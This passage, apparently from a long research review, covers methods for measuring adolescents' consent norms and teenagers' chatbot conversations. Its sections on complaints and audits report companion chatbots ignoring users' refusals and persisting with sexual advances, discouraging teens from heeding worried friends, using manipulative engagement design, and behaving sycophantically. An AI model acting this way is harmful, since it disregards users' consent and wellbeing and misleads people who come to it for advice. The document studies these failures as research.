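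Norm questions are also harder to write than attitude questions. Meiksin (2024), in *Developing and refining social norms measures*, reviewed 40 measures of norms about dating violence and gender and found that no two studies had used the same one. Meiksin then tested draft questions in interviews with young people in England, who found it easier to answer questions about important, publicly visible behaviour in a close-knit group that influenced them. For example, a 14-year-old may have a fair idea of how many couples check each other's phones, because people argue about it at lunch, but she has almost no way of knowing how many couples ask before having sex.

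Statistical requirements can also narrow what a scale covers. The researchers in Eswatini asked 7,709 people aged 13 to 24 about community norms on education, housework, marriage, violence and other subjects. Only four of the 16 questions they analysed formed a coherent scale.

### Vignettes, paid guesses and behaviour

Knob and colleagues note that adolescents often define consent as something said aloud, but real encounters frequently rely on gestures and indirect signals. Vignettes, which are short stories about invented people, come closer to real situations than general statements do. A researcher might write, "Sam and Alex have been together for two weeks. Sam wants to have sex and Alex says nothing. Sam asks again." A computer could randomly replace "two weeks" with "a year", and "says nothing" with "says no" or "says maybe later", which makes six versions. If students rate Sam's behaviour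 as one point more acceptable when the couple has been together for a year, the researcher learns that they are less strict about consent in longer relationships, without asking them directly. The same story can measure norms if students rate what most people in their year would think of Sam.

A vignette leaves out attraction, embarrassment and fear, and a student's rating of a character does not predict what she would do herself. Students who read many versions of a vignette may also work out which details the researchers are varying.

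Two other methods pay people for good guesses. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked participants to rate how socially appropriate an action is, and paid those whose rating matched the most common one. This gives participants a reason to report the rating they think the group shares rather than their own opinion. For example, students might rate "reading a partner's messages while they are in the shower". But they might all choose the answer their teachers would like because it is the easiest to agree on.

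In Cristina Bicchieri's approach, researchers first ask everyone what they personally think is right, then ask them to guess how the others answered and pay them for accurate guesses. Suppose 80% of a year group say it is wrong to keep asking after a refusal, but the average guess is 50%. The 30-point difference directly measures pluralistic ignorance, provided the first answers were honest. If students gave respectable answers instead, the payments reward students for predicting those answers rather than their classmates' real views. Researchers also have to keep the results secret until the study ends, because telling students that 80% of their year disapproves could change the norm.

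Researchers mostly measure consent behaviour by asking teenagers what they did. *Asking for Verbal Sexual Consent and Experiences of Sexual Violence* (Szucs, Pampati and colleagues, 2024) analysed a new question in a national survey of American high-school students: "The last time you had sexual contact, did you ask for consent verbally?" Among the 5,492 who had had sexual contact, 79.8% said yes (84.6% of boys and 74.5% of girls). A girl who consented when her boyfriend asked, but didn't ask him, would have to answer no, which may explain some of the difference.

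Researchers can also observe behaviour, such as how a student responds to a refusal in a classroom role-play or how many incidents of harassment a school records, but this is usually a less direct measure of norms and beliefs about consent. A rise in recorded incidents could mean more harassment or a greater willingness to report it. Behaviour alone does not show what someone believes, since a boy may stop when someone says no because he thinks he should or because he is afraid of getting into trouble.

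### Faults in the answers

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, is a particular problem with consent because many schools teach the approved answer. In the American sample, 80% of students said they had asked for consent aloud the last time, whereas the Dutch respondents averaged 3.1 out of 7 when rating how much they agreed that they always ask aloud. The American question was yes-or-no with one obviously respectable answer, which may have raised the figure, but the two groups also differ in age and country, and "always" is a stricter test than "last time".

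A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing it to the researcher. Half of the students, chosen at random, see three harmless statements, such as "I have a pet", and say how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus "I have kept asking after someone said no". If the first group averages 1.4 and the second 1.6, about 20% of students have kept asking. This method is much less precise than a direct question. With 500 students in each group and typical variation in their counts, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 2.5 points if all 1,000 were asked directly. A list experiment also produces no individual scores, so researchers can't use it to track how one student changes over time.

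Reliability is how consistently a scale measures whatever it measures. A common indicator is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* statements with an average correlation of *r* is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Researchers usually want at least 0.70. Van Stam and colleagues found 0.48 for three statements on whether consent is needed for each sexual activity, which implies an average correlation of about 0.24. Ten statements with the same average correlation would reach about 0.75, but they would take more than three times as long to answer.

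Reliability over time matters even more in a study lasting months. When Emmerink and colleagues repeated their survey after eight weeks, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.70. Even if nobody's views had changed, a student's score would typically differ by around three-quarters of a standard deviation between the two surveys. A change in one student's score would therefore mean little, but averages over hundreds of students are much steadier. Unreliable measures can also make a real effect look smaller than it is.

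Many scales were also written for adults or university students. Only 33 of Van Stam and colleagues' 555 respondents were 16 or 17, and four-fifths of the sample had sexual experience. The original scale mentioned students "on campus", which the Dutch version changed to "peers". Several statements concern the respondent's partner, so a 13-year-old who has never had a partner could only choose "not applicable". An older scale asks whether virginity at marriage is equally important for men and women. When Emmerink and colleagues gave that scale to young Dutch people, its alpha was 0.52, compared with 0.89 for their own scale.

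Young people may also read a question in a way its writers didn't intend. *I feel like it is asking if he is a stalker* explored how young South Africans understood a widely used scale of power in relationships. Participants interpreted several statements differently from what the scale's designers had meant, and many answered in their own words instead of using the set answers. The participant quoted in the title said a question seemed to ask whether a man is a stalker but also whether he cares. Teenagers might be just as divided about a boyfriend who wants to know where his girlfriend is.

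Researchers often adapt adult scales by shortening them, which makes results hard to compare. *Defining and Measuring Sexual Consent*, a review of research on university students, describes a study that used only seven statements from a 39-item consent scale and cut the answer options from seven to four. The study's report did not make clear which statements had been dropped.

A ceiling effect occurs when so many people score near the top that a scale can't register improvement. Victim Support Malta's *Sexual Consent Report* (2026) describes education sessions for 308 young people, many of whom already had a strong basic understanding of consent, including the right to withdraw it. Such students' scores might barely rise if a chatbot taught them something useful, but could fall considerably if it misled them. The opposite problem, a floor effect, appeared when Meiksin tested three new norm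 measures on 1,426 English students. The measures were reliable but not very sensitive to low or moderate levels of harmful norms.

Survey statements that few adolescents agree with at first leave more room for agreement to rise. In one school programme covered by *School-based interventions for sexual education and sexual violence prevention in adolescence*, only 31% of girls initially agreed that victims of physical or sexual violence are never to blame, and 34% agreed midway through the year.

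### When the same score means different things

Adolescents can give the same rating to a survey statement about consent while holding different beliefs about it. For example, a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old might both give 6 out of 7 to the statement "You should always get consent". The 13-year-old knows the word from school-trip forms, where a parent signs once and the permission covers the whole day. The 16-year-old takes it to mean that both people must agree to each step and that either can change their mind.

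Measurement invariance means that people with the same underlying belief give the same answer on average, whatever group they belong to. A simple model shows how it can fail:

score = starting point + slope × belief

Suppose we rate from 0 to 5 how firmly an adolescent believes that each step needs fresh agreement, and each point of belief adds one point to her score on a consent measure. Thirteen-year-olds without this belief still score 4, because they approve of "getting consent" in the sense of getting permission for a school trip. Sixteen-year-olds without it score 2. A 13-year-old whose belief is 2 and a 16-year-old whose belief is 4 would therefore both score 6. If they were the same girl measured three years apart, researchers would report no change, although her belief had risen from 2 to 4.

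Researchers test for invariance in stages. Configural invariance requires the same statements to belong together in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal slopes, and scalar invariance adds equal starting points. Emmerink and colleagues' scale passed the first two tests across three age groups between 16 and 26 but failed the third. Strictly, this means that researchers can study how scores relate to other things but should not compare average scores between ages. Emmerink and colleagues saw no reason to be overly cautious, partly because few scales pass such a strict test. Their reasoning does little to resolve the problem for a study in which every participant gets older. The scale did pass all three tests when the same people answered it twice, but only eight weeks apart.

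Some scales do better, such as the one in *Development and Validation of the Adolescent Bystander Intervention Barrier Perception Scale*, which covers what stops students from intervening in bullying. It passed every test when researchers compared upper-elementary and middle-school students.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users of the same age removes much of this problem, since both groups grow older together. But using a chatbot might change what "consent" means to adolescents. A girl who often discusses relationships with one may pick up the vocabulary of consent and score higher without thinking differently about her boyfriend. Or she might learn a stricter definition, realise that she has not always asked, and rate her behaviour lower even though it has not changed. Questions that describe an action, such as carrying on after someone goes quiet, are less vulnerable to this than questions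 that use the word "consent".

### Permission, and who ends up taking part

Researchers normally need an ethics board's approval to question minors. In the United States, federal rules generally require a parent's permission and the child's agreement, though a board can waive parental permission for some low-risk studies. In the Netherlands, Emmerink and colleagues did not need parental consent because their youngest participants were 16. Such rules make 16 a convenient minimum age, but starting at 16 leaves out the years when many first relationships begin.

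Ethics boards also affect what researchers ask and how they ask it. Van Stam and colleagues had to offer "I prefer not to answer this question" as an option, and 131 of the 686 people they recruited answered none of the consent questions. Bickham and colleagues told the 13- to 17-year-olds in their chatbot survey that they could skip questions, and encouraged them to tell a parent they were taking part. Researchers in many places must inform the authorities if a child reports abuse, and must warn participants about this in advance. Questions about invented people are less likely to prompt such a disclosure than questions about a teenager's own experiences, so they are easier to get approved.

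Requiring parental permission can also distort who takes part. For the teenage panel in *Spotlight on Health* (2026), NORC recruited 13- to 17-year-olds through adults in its existing panel, with a parent's or guardian's consent. These families may be more comfortable with surveys than most. A permission form for a study of companion chatbots and sexual consent would skew the sample even more, because teenagers who secretly use such chatbots have good reason not to take the form home. Suppose 200 of a school's 1,000 students secretly use one. If 30% of them and 70% of the other students take part, 60 of the 620 participants will be secret users. That is less than 10% of the sample, compared with 20% of the school, and the secret users who take part may be those with the most relaxed parents.

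Knob and colleagues recruited through social media, which avoids some of this but attracts teenagers who are interested in the subject or have time to spare. They weighted their results to match the Swiss population by age, sex and region, but weighting on these traits cannot correct for differences in interest.

Anonymity encourages students to answer honestly, but in a long study it prevents researchers from linking each student's answers over time. In the school programme with the question about blaming victims, students who tended to score higher were more likely to miss the five-month follow-up, so the average could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. As a compromise, students can create a code from details only they know, which lets researchers match the questionnaires without collecting names.

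### A minimal set of measures for a long study

Students will not answer a 39-item scale honestly several times a year, so a long study needs a short questionnaire, ideally one that takes about ten minutes. The table uses phone-checking as an example. Researchers could also ask the first three questions about two or three other behaviours, including, for comparison, one that people seldom discuss with chatbots.

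| Measure | Example | When |
|---|---|---|
| Personal attitude | "How acceptable is it to look through a partner's phone without asking?" | Every survey |
| Descriptive norm | "Of every ten students in your year with a partner, how many do this?" | Every survey |
| Injunctive norm | "Of every ten students in your year, how many think it is wrong?" | Every survey |
| Consent beliefs | Two randomised vignettes about hesitation, refusal or a change of mind | Every survey |
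| Behaviour | "In the past month, have you looked through a partner's phone without asking?" | Every survey, for students with a partner |
| Desirability bias | A list experiment on the same behaviour | Once, in a large separate sample |

If whole year groups take part, researchers can measure pluralistic ignorance without extra questions by comparing students' guesses about their classmates with the classmates' own answers. Asking some students the same questions twice within two weeks, before the main study begins, would show how much scores vary by chance. The wording should then stay the same throughout the study, even if researchers later think of a better question. It would also help to ask students in every survey to explain "consent" in their own words, to see whether their understanding of the word has changed.

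## Records of what young people and chatbots say to each other

A long study also needs to measure exposure, and conversation records are a better measure than teenagers' memories. Every theory described above except displacement depends on what the conversations contain. For example, a chatbot can hardly have taught a girl that phone-checking is normal if it never discussed the subject with her.

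Nobody has published an ideal record, which would cover both sides of every chatbot conversation a representative group of adolescents had over a whole school year. Researchers have instead used keystrokes, donated chat histories, app reviews, Reddit posts and tests by adults posing as teenagers, each of which leaves out something important.

### What 3,363 young people typed

The most informative record so far comes from *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026). Psychologists from the University of North Carolina, including Eva Telzer, worked with employees of Aura, which sells a parental monitoring app. Parents install the app on a child's phone or tablet, and families can add a keyboard that records what the child types. The researchers analysed what 3,363 young Americans typed into 88 chatbot apps between January and September 2025, before Character.AI restricted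 minors' use.

They divided the text into "user-app-days". One user-app-day is everything that one person typed into one app on one day, so a girl who used both ChatGPT and Character.AI on a Tuesday would contribute two. A language model then labelled each of the 42,355 user-app-days with every theme that appeared in it at least once. Here are seven of the 11 themes:

| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of users with at least one such day |
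|---|---|---|
| Using the chatbot as a tool, for example for schoolwork | 62% | 83% |
| Violence | 15% | 21% |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% |
| Chatting as with a friend | 6% | 25% |
| Support for sadness or anxiety | 3% | 12% |
| Help with real social situations | 3% | 15% |

An activity's share of days can differ greatly from its share of users. Sexual role-play involved 544 users and help with real social situations involved 518, but sexual role-play appeared on five times as many user-app-days, an average of about 12 per user involved compared with 2.4 for social help. A few heavy users can dominate the totals. Half of all users had no more than four days of recorded chatbot use, while the most active had 247. If nine children each did homework with a chatbot on four days and one other child role-played on 64 days, role-play would make up 64% of the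 days but involve 10% of the children.

Use also varied with age. Users aged 16 and 17 treated the chatbot as a tool on 80% of user-app-days, compared with about half among children under 12. Sexual role-play appeared on 11–19% of user-app-days in the age groups under 12, but on no more than 8% at 16 and 17. The overall figure was 15%, so the remaining users, who were aged 12 to 15 or of unknown age, must have averaged at least 16%, which suggests that sexual role-play did not simply decline with age.

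The figures for the youngest users are unreliable. Only 429 users were recorded as under 12, and eight of these were listed as one year old, so some parents must have entered the wrong birth year or shared the device. Maheux and colleagues also point out that parents may choose to monitor younger children who already take risks, while older teenagers may be better at avoiding monitoring, for instance by borrowing a friend's phone. Either could create an age difference in the data that does not exist among young people in general.

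Most use of general-purpose chatbots was practical, while role-play was common on companion apps such as Character.AI, PolyBuzz and CHAI. But ChatGPT was so popular that it appeared under every theme. More than 450 users chatted with it as they would with a friend, and more than 100 used it for romantic role-play. A study that measured only companion app use would miss these uses of ChatGPT.

To check the language model, two people labelled samples by hand, including 40 records that both of them labelled. They agreed on 96.1% of individual labels, which sounds better than it is. Most themes are absent on most days, so two careless coders who rarely ticked anything would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

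κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance alone would produce 87% agreement, 96.1% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.70, the average Maheux and colleagues report. Researchers usually consider this substantial agreement. Against the human labels, the model scored 0.81 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the correct labels it found. That is good enough for broad themes, but individual days will often have a wrong label.

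For research on norms, the main limitation is that the keyboard recorded only what the young person typed. The researchers could not see whether the chatbot refused a request, went along with it or raised the subject itself. In a day of romantic role-play, the chatbot's character might have asked before every step or ignored every refusal. The labels also describe the subject of a conversation rather than the norms expressed in it. If the 14-year-old had asked about her boyfriend's phone, her question would probably have been labelled as tool use or social help, and the chatbot's answer would not have been recorded.

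Even the label for violence covers very different things, because it applied to any mention of hitting or shooting, and young people often stage chaos for fun. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), which examines how young people use Character.AI, describes a 14-year-old who enjoyed role-playing as a small child who threw a cockroach at his father. The researchers compare such play with the dark scenarios young people invent in The Sims, a computer game about simulated households.

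Maheux and colleagues think their figures probably understate risky use, because these children had unusually watchful parents and could switch the keyboard off. That is plausible, but some parents may have bought the app because they were already worried, which would push the figures up. The data also omit voice conversations, web browsers and chatbots inside other apps, such as Snapchat. The true figures for American children could therefore be higher or lower. Six of the nine researchers worked for Aura, which has a commercial interest in parents' concerns about chatbots.

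### Donated conversations

Donated chat histories include the chatbot's replies. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 adults in Europe and the United States to request and share their ChatGPT histories. These contained about 825,000 exchanges, each a message and its reply, from December 2022 to January 2026. The average participant's history covered 714 days, long enough to study gradual change.

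But all the donors were adults, and only 57 were under 25. They also needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The typical user in the keystroke study, with four days of use and about six messages a day, would not have qualified. These histories therefore show what committed adult users discuss and how those discussions develop.

Having both sides of a conversation also lets researchers see who leads it. Karnam and colleagues found that users accepted at least one suggestion from ChatGPT in about 11% of conversations early on, and in almost 50% later. For example, if a chatbot offered to draft a message asking the boyfriend for his passcode and the girl accepted by replying "yes please", the keystroke study would have recorded only those two words.

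Collections from young people are much smaller. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 344 conversations from 15 Americans aged 13 to 21, obtained with parental consent. Each participant went through their history on a video call with a researcher and chose what to share. Yu and colleagues took the excerpts they showed to parents and experts from a similar collection of 253 Character.AI conversations from 11 people in the same age range. Some of those conversations took 40 minutes to read.

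*YouthSafe* divides its conversations into 3,999 exchanges and classifies 918 of them (23%) as risky, including 398 that involved sexual content or intimate boundaries. The 23% figure can't be generalized to all young people's exchanges with chatbots, because 15 volunteers chose which conversations to share and may have left out the most embarrassing ones. The definition of risk is also broad. It includes a chatbot "providing relationship advice", so a reply that told a boy to take no for an answer could count as risky. A risk score of this kind would therefore be a poor measure of exposure to harmful norms.

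Chatbot companies have the fullest records. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a random sample of a million conversations with its chatbot Claude, which only adults may use, and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. About 6% of these sought personal guidance, and 12% of those were about relationships, or roughly 0.7% of all conversations. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 25% of the relationship conversations, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Unlike donated chat histories, a random sample can show what is typical among a chatbot's users. However, no company has published a comparable analysis of teenagers' conversations, and outsiders can't inspect the transcripts.

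### Complaints about chatbots

The companion chatbot Replika has often ignored refusals, according to its users. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) started with 154,315 reviews of Replika written in Google's app store between 2017 and 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, kept the 35,105 negative ones, and had a language model search these for complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. It flagged 1,040 reviews, and human readers rejected 240 of them. In 177 of the remaining 800, users complained that the chatbot had persisted with unwanted sexual behaviour, often after they objected. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

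These reviews are good evidence that a widely used chatbot has behaved in ways that disregard consent, but they do not show how often. Such complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews, but most users never write a review, and those who do may be unusually angry or pleased. The complaints also varied with the version of the app. They peaked in December 2022, when Replika extended a feature for sending sexual pictures, and became much rarer after the company restricted sexual features.

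Teenagers seem to have had similar experiences, mostly with Character.AI. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) collected Reddit posts about AI companions and used a language model to guess which came from 13- to 17-year-olds. Some users described characters that kept making advances after being told to stop, which the paper suggests could present consent as "negotiable rather than decisive". Another user said practising with a chatbot had given him the confidence to tell his crush he liked him. The search used words linked to attachment, distress and overuse, so the number of troubling posts is weak evidence of how common such experiences are among teenagers in general.

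For *Invisible No More*, a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) searched more widely for evidence of harm. Their search, which ended in January 2026, found 2,345 studies. After reading them more closely, they kept only 12 academic studies and four reports from other organisations. Six of the academic studies concerned Replika, nine used data from 2023 or earlier, and only five were peer-reviewed.

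One of the report's categories, replies that normalise abuse, comes close to the question of norms. It includes replies that agree with a rape myth, make light of violence or fail to challenge a misogynistic remark. The small number of studies reflects how little research exists and does not indicate how common such replies are. McGlynn and colleagues also left out studies of chatbots that support victims, so their review cannot show whether chatbots more often reinforce harmful norms or counter them.

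### Why an audit shows what is possible

In an audit, adults pose as teenagers, send a chatbot prepared messages and record its replies. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that testers easily drew companion chatbots into sexual conversations, even with Character.AI's safeguards for teenagers switched on. When testers mentioned that their friends were worried about them, the chatbots discouraged them from listening to those friends. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the five most popular companion apps and found that all used manipulative design to increase engagement and spending.

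For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed, including alerts to parents about suicidal thoughts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), OpenAI objected that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work.

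Even a flawless audit would show only what a chatbot can be brought to write. How often teenagers read such replies also depends on what they ask:

usual rate = sum over all kinds of message of (share of real messages × rate of bad replies)

An audit can estimate how often a chatbot gives bad advice on a topic, but estimating how often teenagers raise that topic requires records of real use. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice in reply to 30% of test questions about refusals and none of the others. If one in every 1,000 messages from real teenagers is about a refusal, the overall rate of bad replies is 0.001 × 0.30, or three in 10,000. For a boy who role-plays such scenes every night, and half of whose messages involve a refusal, the rate is 0.5 × 0.30, or 15%.

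Even the 30% figure may not hold in real conversations. Testers often push a chatbot towards a bad reply, which would make the figure too high. But they also tend to use new accounts and keep conversations short, which could make it too low, because safeguards may weaken over a long exchange. In Anthropic's data, sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Audits are most useful for comparing chatbots, or versions of the same chatbot, on identical prompts.

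*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined descriptions of popular Character.AI characters and found that only 5% set out a non-intimate relationship. This shows what Character.AI offers, but not which characters teenagers choose or how the conversations go.

### Turning conversations into an exposure score

With both sides of the conversations, researchers could calculate how much each adolescent has read for and against a particular norm. They would choose a narrow subject, such as phone-checking, and find every chatbot reply about it. They would then give each reply two scores, one for how common it makes the behaviour seem and one for how acceptable. Each score would be +1 if the reply makes the behaviour seem more so, −1 if less so, and 0 if neither.

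The amount of text can serve as a weight, so that a long discussion counts for more than a passing remark. If reply *i* has the code *cᵢ* and contains *wᵢ* words, the exposure score is

E = Σ *wᵢcᵢ*

The table applies this to an invented year of replies to the 14-year-old.

| Reply | Words | Common | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| October: plenty of couples do it, but it tends to damage trust | 120 | +1 | −1 |
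| January: your friend overreacted when someone looked through hers | 80 | 0 | +1 |
| March: ask him before you look | 100 | 0 | −1 |
| All year: French homework | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure score** | | **+120** | **−140** |

Her conversations have made phone-checking seem more common but less acceptable, and a single combined score would hide these opposite changes. Her total word count of 5,300 would be even less informative, since almost all of those words are about French.

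A student can also score zero either by never discussing phone-checking or by reading as much in favour of it as against it, such as 1,000 words of each. Researchers should therefore record the words in favour and the words against separately. For the girl's acceptability score, they would record 80 words in favour and 220 against.

The choice of weights matters because some conversations are much longer than others. In the keystroke study, users typed the most words on days with violence, followed by days with sexual and romantic role-play. Weighting by words would make these conversations count heavily, even if a single sentence of advice is more persuasive than an hour of fiction. Counting each conversation once would reduce their influence. Researchers could also give older replies less weight, assuming their effects fade. Since nobody knows which weighting is right, researchers should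 choose one before looking at the data on beliefs, then check whether the others give similar results.

Coders should score role-play by the scene rather than by the message, because a refusal, the persistence that follows and the character's eventual delight may be many messages apart, and each may look harmless by itself. For each scene, they should record what happens after someone says no. The scene gets +1 for making persistence seem acceptable if the persistence succeeds, and −1 if the other character stops.

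Researchers should also code the user's own messages. If the girl writes that everyone checks phones and the chatbot agrees, the reply's +1 partly reflects a belief she already had, whereas if the chatbot raises the idea first, it has added something new. Without this distinction, a sycophantic chatbot's exposure score would largely measure the user's own opinions.

A year of conversations from hundreds of students is too much to code by hand, so a language model would have to do most of the coding. Two people should first code the same sample independently and revise their instructions until they agree well. They can then test the model on replies that nobody used when writing the instructions. Ordinary moderation software would not be adequate. *YouthSafe* reports that OpenAI's moderation tool caught less than 5% of the risky exchanges in a mix of real and artificial ones.

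When a subject is rare, many of the model's flags will be wrong. If 100 of 10,000 replies concern consent, a model that finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 90 replies correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 15% of its flags would be right. People therefore need to read the flagged replies, as Namvarpour and colleagues did with the Replika reviews, and a random sample of the others to see what the model missed. They should also check its accuracy separately by age and app, because a model that misses the slang of 13-year-olds would make them appear less exposed than they are.

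### Why content does not establish an effect

Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would measure only what an adolescent had been shown. One girl with a score of −140 might have skimmed the replies, another might already have agreed with them, and a third might have changed her mind. The content could also move an adolescent's views in the opposite direction. Many of the Replika reviewers, including some who said they were minors, were disgusted when the chatbot ignored their objections. Coders would mark such a scene as favouring persistence, but it may have strengthened these reviewers' belief that persistence is wrong. Users who were not bothered would have had less reason to write a review, and nobody knows how many there were.

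None of these studies measured the users' norms or consent beliefs before and after their conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. Researchers would at least have to compare exposure scores with questionnaires from the same adolescents. If girls who had read more chatbot replies in favour of phone-checking also found it more acceptable, the replies might have persuaded them, but confounding or reverse causation could also explain the link.

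## Surveys taken at one point in time

Researchers who study television have faced this problem since the 1970s. Most relied on cross-sectional surveys, which question each person once and compare people with more exposure to people with less. Most surveys of young chatbot users have the same design, so the long argument over television is a good guide to what these surveys can show.

### Heavy and light viewers

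A single survey can test cultivation theory's prediction that people who say they watch more television are more likely to hold beliefs that match its messages (Potter, *Cultivation Theory and Research*, 1994). In an example from the communication textbook *A First Look*, heavy viewers thought 5% of people worked in law enforcement, while light viewers thought 1% did.

Researchers usually summarise such comparisons with the correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 0 means that the two scores don't rise or fall together. *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014) cites an early meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) that found an average correlation of 0.091 between viewing and beliefs. Pooling 406 separate samples from the 1970s onwards gives 0.107, with little change over the decades. For social media, *Cultivation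 and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found an average of 0.123 across 66 samples. The correlations were higher in younger samples, and when researchers asked about particular kinds of content instead of social media use in general.

These correlations are weak. If scores follow a bell curve and viewers are split into a heavier and a lighter half, a correlation of 0.107 means that about 53% of the heavier half are closer to television's version of the world than the typical person is, compared with 47% of the lighter half. The television studies with smaller samples tended to find larger correlations. This often happens when small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished, so the true average may be even lower.

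Critics doubted that television caused even this much. Jamieson and Romer describe a 1979 study in Toronto by Doob and Macdonald, who found that heavy viewing no longer predicted fear once they controlled for neighbourhood crime, which means comparing heavy and light viewers from equally dangerous areas. People in dangerous areas may stay in and watch more television, and they have good reason to be afraid. Two other critics, Hughes and Hirsch, reanalysed the surveys that George Gerbner's team had used and found that the effect disappeared when they controlled for demographics. They argued that people with low incomes or little education watched more television and were also more mistrustful for other reasons.

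Gerbner's team replied that television affects different groups differently, through what they called mainstreaming and resonance, so a single average can hide real effects. That may be true, but if the theory allows heavy viewers to be more fearful in one group, less fearful in another and no different overall, it is hard to see what survey result would count against it.

Jamieson and Romer tried to avoid the dispute by comparing years instead of people, since the population's mix of incomes and education barely changes from one year to the next. They counted violent scenes in popular American dramas from 1972 to 2010. In years when the dramas were more violent than the long-term trend, more Americans told Gallup that they were afraid to walk alone at night near home, even after allowing for actual crime rates. But the share who thought local crime had increased was no higher. Television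 may therefore have made people more afraid without changing their beliefs about how common crime is, the beliefs that cultivation theory is mainly about. The evidence is thin, though. There were only 25 years of data on fear, and the survey question about crime asked whether it had risen, not how common it was.

### What the chatbot surveys measured

The largest chatbot survey, reported in the preprint *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI* (2026), covers adolescents. Czech teachers supervised an online questionnaire in class, and researchers analysed the answers of 42,772 pupils aged 13 to 17. The researchers sorted the pupils into three groups by self-esteem. The table leaves out the middle group, whose answers fell between those of the other two.

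| Share of pupils who... | High self-esteem | Low self-esteem |
|---|---|---|
| have talked to AI as a friend | 25% | 43% |
| think AI could replace friends | 11% | 23% |
| think AI could replace a romantic partner | 6% | 12% |
| have talked to AI about relationships and feelings | 11% | 22% |
| have practised talking to a romantic partner with AI | 16% | 25% |
| would rather ask AI than a person about relationships or sex | 27% | 39% |

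More than a quarter of even the confident pupils would rather take these questions to AI than to a person, which gives chatbots plenty of opportunity to influence them. But the researchers didn't ask what pupils consider normal or acceptable between people. "AI could replace friends" is a belief about AI, and a pupil who has never used a chatbot could hold it. The analysis also compared pupils by self-esteem, not by how much they used AI, so it does not show whether heavier users hold different beliefs.

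Rebecca Ortiz, who studies media and sexual health at Syracuse University, came closer to the subject of consent. She and her colleagues asked 1,500 people aged 18 to 21 about their use of AI and their romantic boundaries and communication. *Researcher Examines Use of AI in Young Adults’ Romantic Lives* (Dwyer, 2026), the university's article about the survey, reports that about 360 of them had used AI for romantic companionship. Some had used it to practise flirting, and one had rehearsed how to cheer up a partner. Ortiz also found that some AI companions turned sexually aggressive almost as soon as a user showed romantic interest.

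She says romantic AI use may go along with "less healthy romantic beliefs and behaviors" for some users, though it does not necessarily cause them. Dwyer's article has no figures on boundaries or consent, and Ortiz does not appear to have published the full results, so the strength of this link is unknown. The survey did find norms about AI romance itself. Many respondents called it weird or unacceptable, and most thought it was uncommon among people their age, although about one in four respondents had tried it.

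*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. The report comes from two organisations that promote marriage and family life, the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies. Of those surveyed, 15% said they often chatted with a romantic AI companion. The researchers compared everyone else with the 9% who often did this and also often role-played, controlling for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

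| Estimated chance of... | Regular users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| a highly stable relationship | 28% | 42% |
| high-quality communication | 74% | 82% |
| high satisfaction | 57% | 49% |

The report mistakenly describes the difference in communication as a 40% decrease in likelihood. The *odds*, meaning the chance of good communication divided by the chance of not having it, fell by 40%. The likelihood fell from 82% to 74%, or by about a tenth. For stability, the report gives a 46% decrease, but the likelihood fell by about a third. The report also gives the share of regular users who found it easier to talk about their feelings with AI than with people as 68% in the summary but 88% in the main text.

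Willoughby and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether AI companions harm relationships or people in unstable relationships turn to AI, though they write without qualification in a summary heading that the companions "decrease the stability of real-life relationships". Neither explanation easily accounts for why regular users were also more satisfied with physical intimacy.

The survey is more useful for comparing personal attitudes with expected disapproval. Only 32% of regular users thought it was bad to keep their AI companion secret from a partner, but among frequent users who had not told their partner everything, 52% expected the partner to disapprove. Deseret News (2026) quotes Willoughby as saying users don't consider the conversations cheating but would not want a partner to read the transcript, because it would look like cheating.

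### One correlation, four explanations

The strongest link in these surveys between AI use and attitudes to the opposite sex comes from a student paper, *Digital companions* (Arvidsson, 2026). Arvidsson surveyed 401 British men aged 18 to 25, most of them recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Arvidsson wrote the paper at Durham University with a supervisor and shared it on the Laidlaw Scholars Network, a site for student researchers. No journal seems to have published it.

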